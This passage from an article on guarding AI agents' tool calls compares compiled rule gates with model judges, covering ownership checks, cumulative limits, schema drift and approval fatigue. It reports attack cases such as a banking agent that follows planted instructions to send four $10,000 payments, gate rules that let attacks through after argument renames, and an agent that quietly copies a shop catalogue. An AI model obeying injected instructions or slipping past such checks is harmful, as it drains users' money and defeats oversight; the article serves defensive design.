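    if not facts.unused_yes:
        return "BLOCK: no confirmation"
    return "ALLOW"
```

The first test needs only the call's arguments. The second also needs the booking's owner, which the gate records when the agent looks up the booking. If the agent hasn't looked it up, the gate blocks the call. The third needs the conversation, but only to find a "yes" that the agent has not yet used. No test covers the fourth rule, because the program would have to work out what the "yes" referred to.

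Google's judge would receive the same four rules, written as English sentences. In every row of the next table except the fourth, the customer has agreed to cancel Lisbon. The judge's verdicts are the ones it should return if it reads the conversation correctly.

| Call | What decides it | Compiled gate | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-1042 (Lisbon), "email" | All four rules | Allows | Should allow |
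| B-1042, "none" | The arguments | Blocks | Should deny |
| B-2210, another customer's booking | The stored owner | Blocks | Should deny if the conversation shows who owns it |
| B-1042, before the customer answers | Whether there was a "yes" | Blocks | Should deny |
| B-1043 (Porto), "email" | What the "yes" referred to | Allows | Should deny if the conversation shows that this is Porto |

The last row shows the main advantage of a judge, which depends on what information the judge receives. Anthropic's judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls. The company leaves out tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions, and the agent's explanations because they might sway the judge. A judge with only this input would have the customer's request for "Lisbon" but could not determine whether B-1043 is Lisbon or Porto. In a very similar example from Anthropic,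 a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name. The judge is supposed to block such a call because the user never identified that job, so it would probably also block a correct guess.

A stored record is better for checking ownership than a judge's reading of the conversation. The booking system should make this check itself, which the Melbourne gym's system apparently failed to do. A compiled gate doesn't automatically include the check. None of the 15 rules that Yu and colleagues compiled for the airline and the shop compares the customer with the owner of the reservation or order.

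A program should also enforce fixed limits. Google's documentation suggests having the judge enforce rules such as a maximum refund of $80, which a program can check without error. In a separate demonstration, Google uses fixed checks outside the model. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes how these checks block a $10,000 refund demanded by a customer with a $149 order, whatever the model decides. A company can apply the exact rules first and send only the remaining calls to a judge.

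A September 2026 survey of authorisation designs by Surapani and colleagues, covering 89 sources, offers a way to decide which check goes where. It separates two questions about each call. The first is who passed authority to whom, from the person through the company and the agent to the tool. The second is where the information behind the call came from. A customer can give the hotel's agent authority over two bookings, and no document the agent reads can extend that authority to a third. The ownership test addresses the first question, and Google's intent check and the NOMOS rule about targets mostly address the second.

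The survey also examines whether people can trace an agent's actions to a person, limit them to what that person delegated, and challenge them later. Few documented deployments reliably allow all three. Both gates make actions easier to challenge, since NOMOS identifies the rule behind each block and Google logs a reason for each verdict. However, these records mainly help the company and the user, because a stranger who loses a gym place would still have to find out that an agent was responsible.

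### Permitted calls that do harm together

A gate that considers each call separately can allow a series of calls that no one would approve as a whole. Google gives a sample rule that limits account credits to $50 per interaction. Two credits of $30 each are under the limit, but together they exceed it. A program needs to keep a running total:

```python
def within_limit(call, earlier_credits):
    return sum(earlier_credits) + call.arguments["credit_amount"] <= 50
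```

Keeping a total is easy within one conversation but harder when the customer starts a second one or the company runs several agents, because the programs must share a record. The developer must also know in advance what to add up. Surapani and colleagues call these limits aggregation bounds and consider them one of the field's two main unsolved problems, along with enforcement at the moment of the call.

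In one run of the NOMOS banking tests, the user only asked a question, but the Llama agent followed instructions planted in the data and sent four payments of $10,000 to someone in the account's payment history. Each payment satisfied the rules, which didn't limit the amount or number of payments. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring a matching request for each payment, but they haven't tested this. The airline and the shop have some protection of this kind because each "yes" covers only one change.

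Other harmful combinations involve different tools. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, but doing one after the other can leak the file. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends plain-language rules to prevent unsafe combinations of tools. The judge is suited to this in principle because its input includes the chat history, though Google publishes no measurements of how well it works.

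A company can also look for patterns in the log. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026) describes an agent that lists a shop's stock 100 items at a time until it has copied the entire catalogue. No single call breaks a rule or causes an error. Google's system first runs a statistical scan of all sessions, which takes little compute and flags this one for its many repeated calls. A language model then reads the session and identifies the copying, and the system reports it to the company's security staff. This is useful for detecting a copied catalogue, but it comes too late to stop an irreversible payment or cancellation.

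### Tools that change after someone writes the rules

Both gates depend on descriptions of the tools, which can become outdated, a problem known as schema drift. Suppose the hotel's developers change `cancel_booking` so that it also charges a late fee, but leave the schema and description alone. The compiled gate would apply the same rules as before and the judge would still read "Cancel a hotel booking," so neither would have any sign of the new fee.

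Changes to a schema can also disable a rule. When Yu and colleagues first compiled rules for three of the AgentDojo settings, some rules checked an argument called `recipient` when the tool used a different name, such as `recipients`. The gate had nothing to check and let the calls through. All 15 successful attacks in Slack involved a rule with this fault. After they added a check for mismatched names, no attack in Slack succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3% because the repaired rule also blocked ordinary messages.

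NOMOS compares argument names only when it compiles the rules. If a developer renamed an argument later, the old rules would load without a warning. A company could avoid this by recompiling whenever a schema changes and refusing to load rules made for an older version. These steps still wouldn't detect the late fee, because the schema stayed the same. Developers would have to run the tool in a test system and compare its effects with its description to detect it.

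A judge handles a renamed argument better, since it can infer that `recipients` means the people who will receive the email. But it relies more on the tools' written descriptions. Google Cloud advises developers to describe tools in more detail than a person would need, but it cuts each tool description to 750 characters and each parameter description to 300, and logs a message when it does. A warning at the end of a long description, such as one about a late fee, would not reach the judge.

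### People who approve without reading

The traditional alternative to both gates is to ask the user. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that Google's tools for connecting agents to its office software require the user's confirmation before an agent sends email, changes who can see a file or makes bulk edits. Asking works only if people read the requests. Anthropic put the approval rate in Claude Code at 97% in August 2026, but that figure doesn't show whether users read the requests.

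To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's judge blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved, and missed only 6 that the testers had refused.

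The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the judge's rate stayed the same. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but the exact figures may not apply to real work, because the testers had none of their own files at stake and may have been less careful than a developer would be. Anthropic also sells the product that the results favour.

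People do pay attention to some approval requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans appear less often than permission requests and are probably easier to judge than single commands, much as a plainly worded prompt would have been easier to judge in the gym case.

Anthropic made its judge the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. If the judge blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They are more likely to do this carefully if they haven't already approved 50 routine commands that day.
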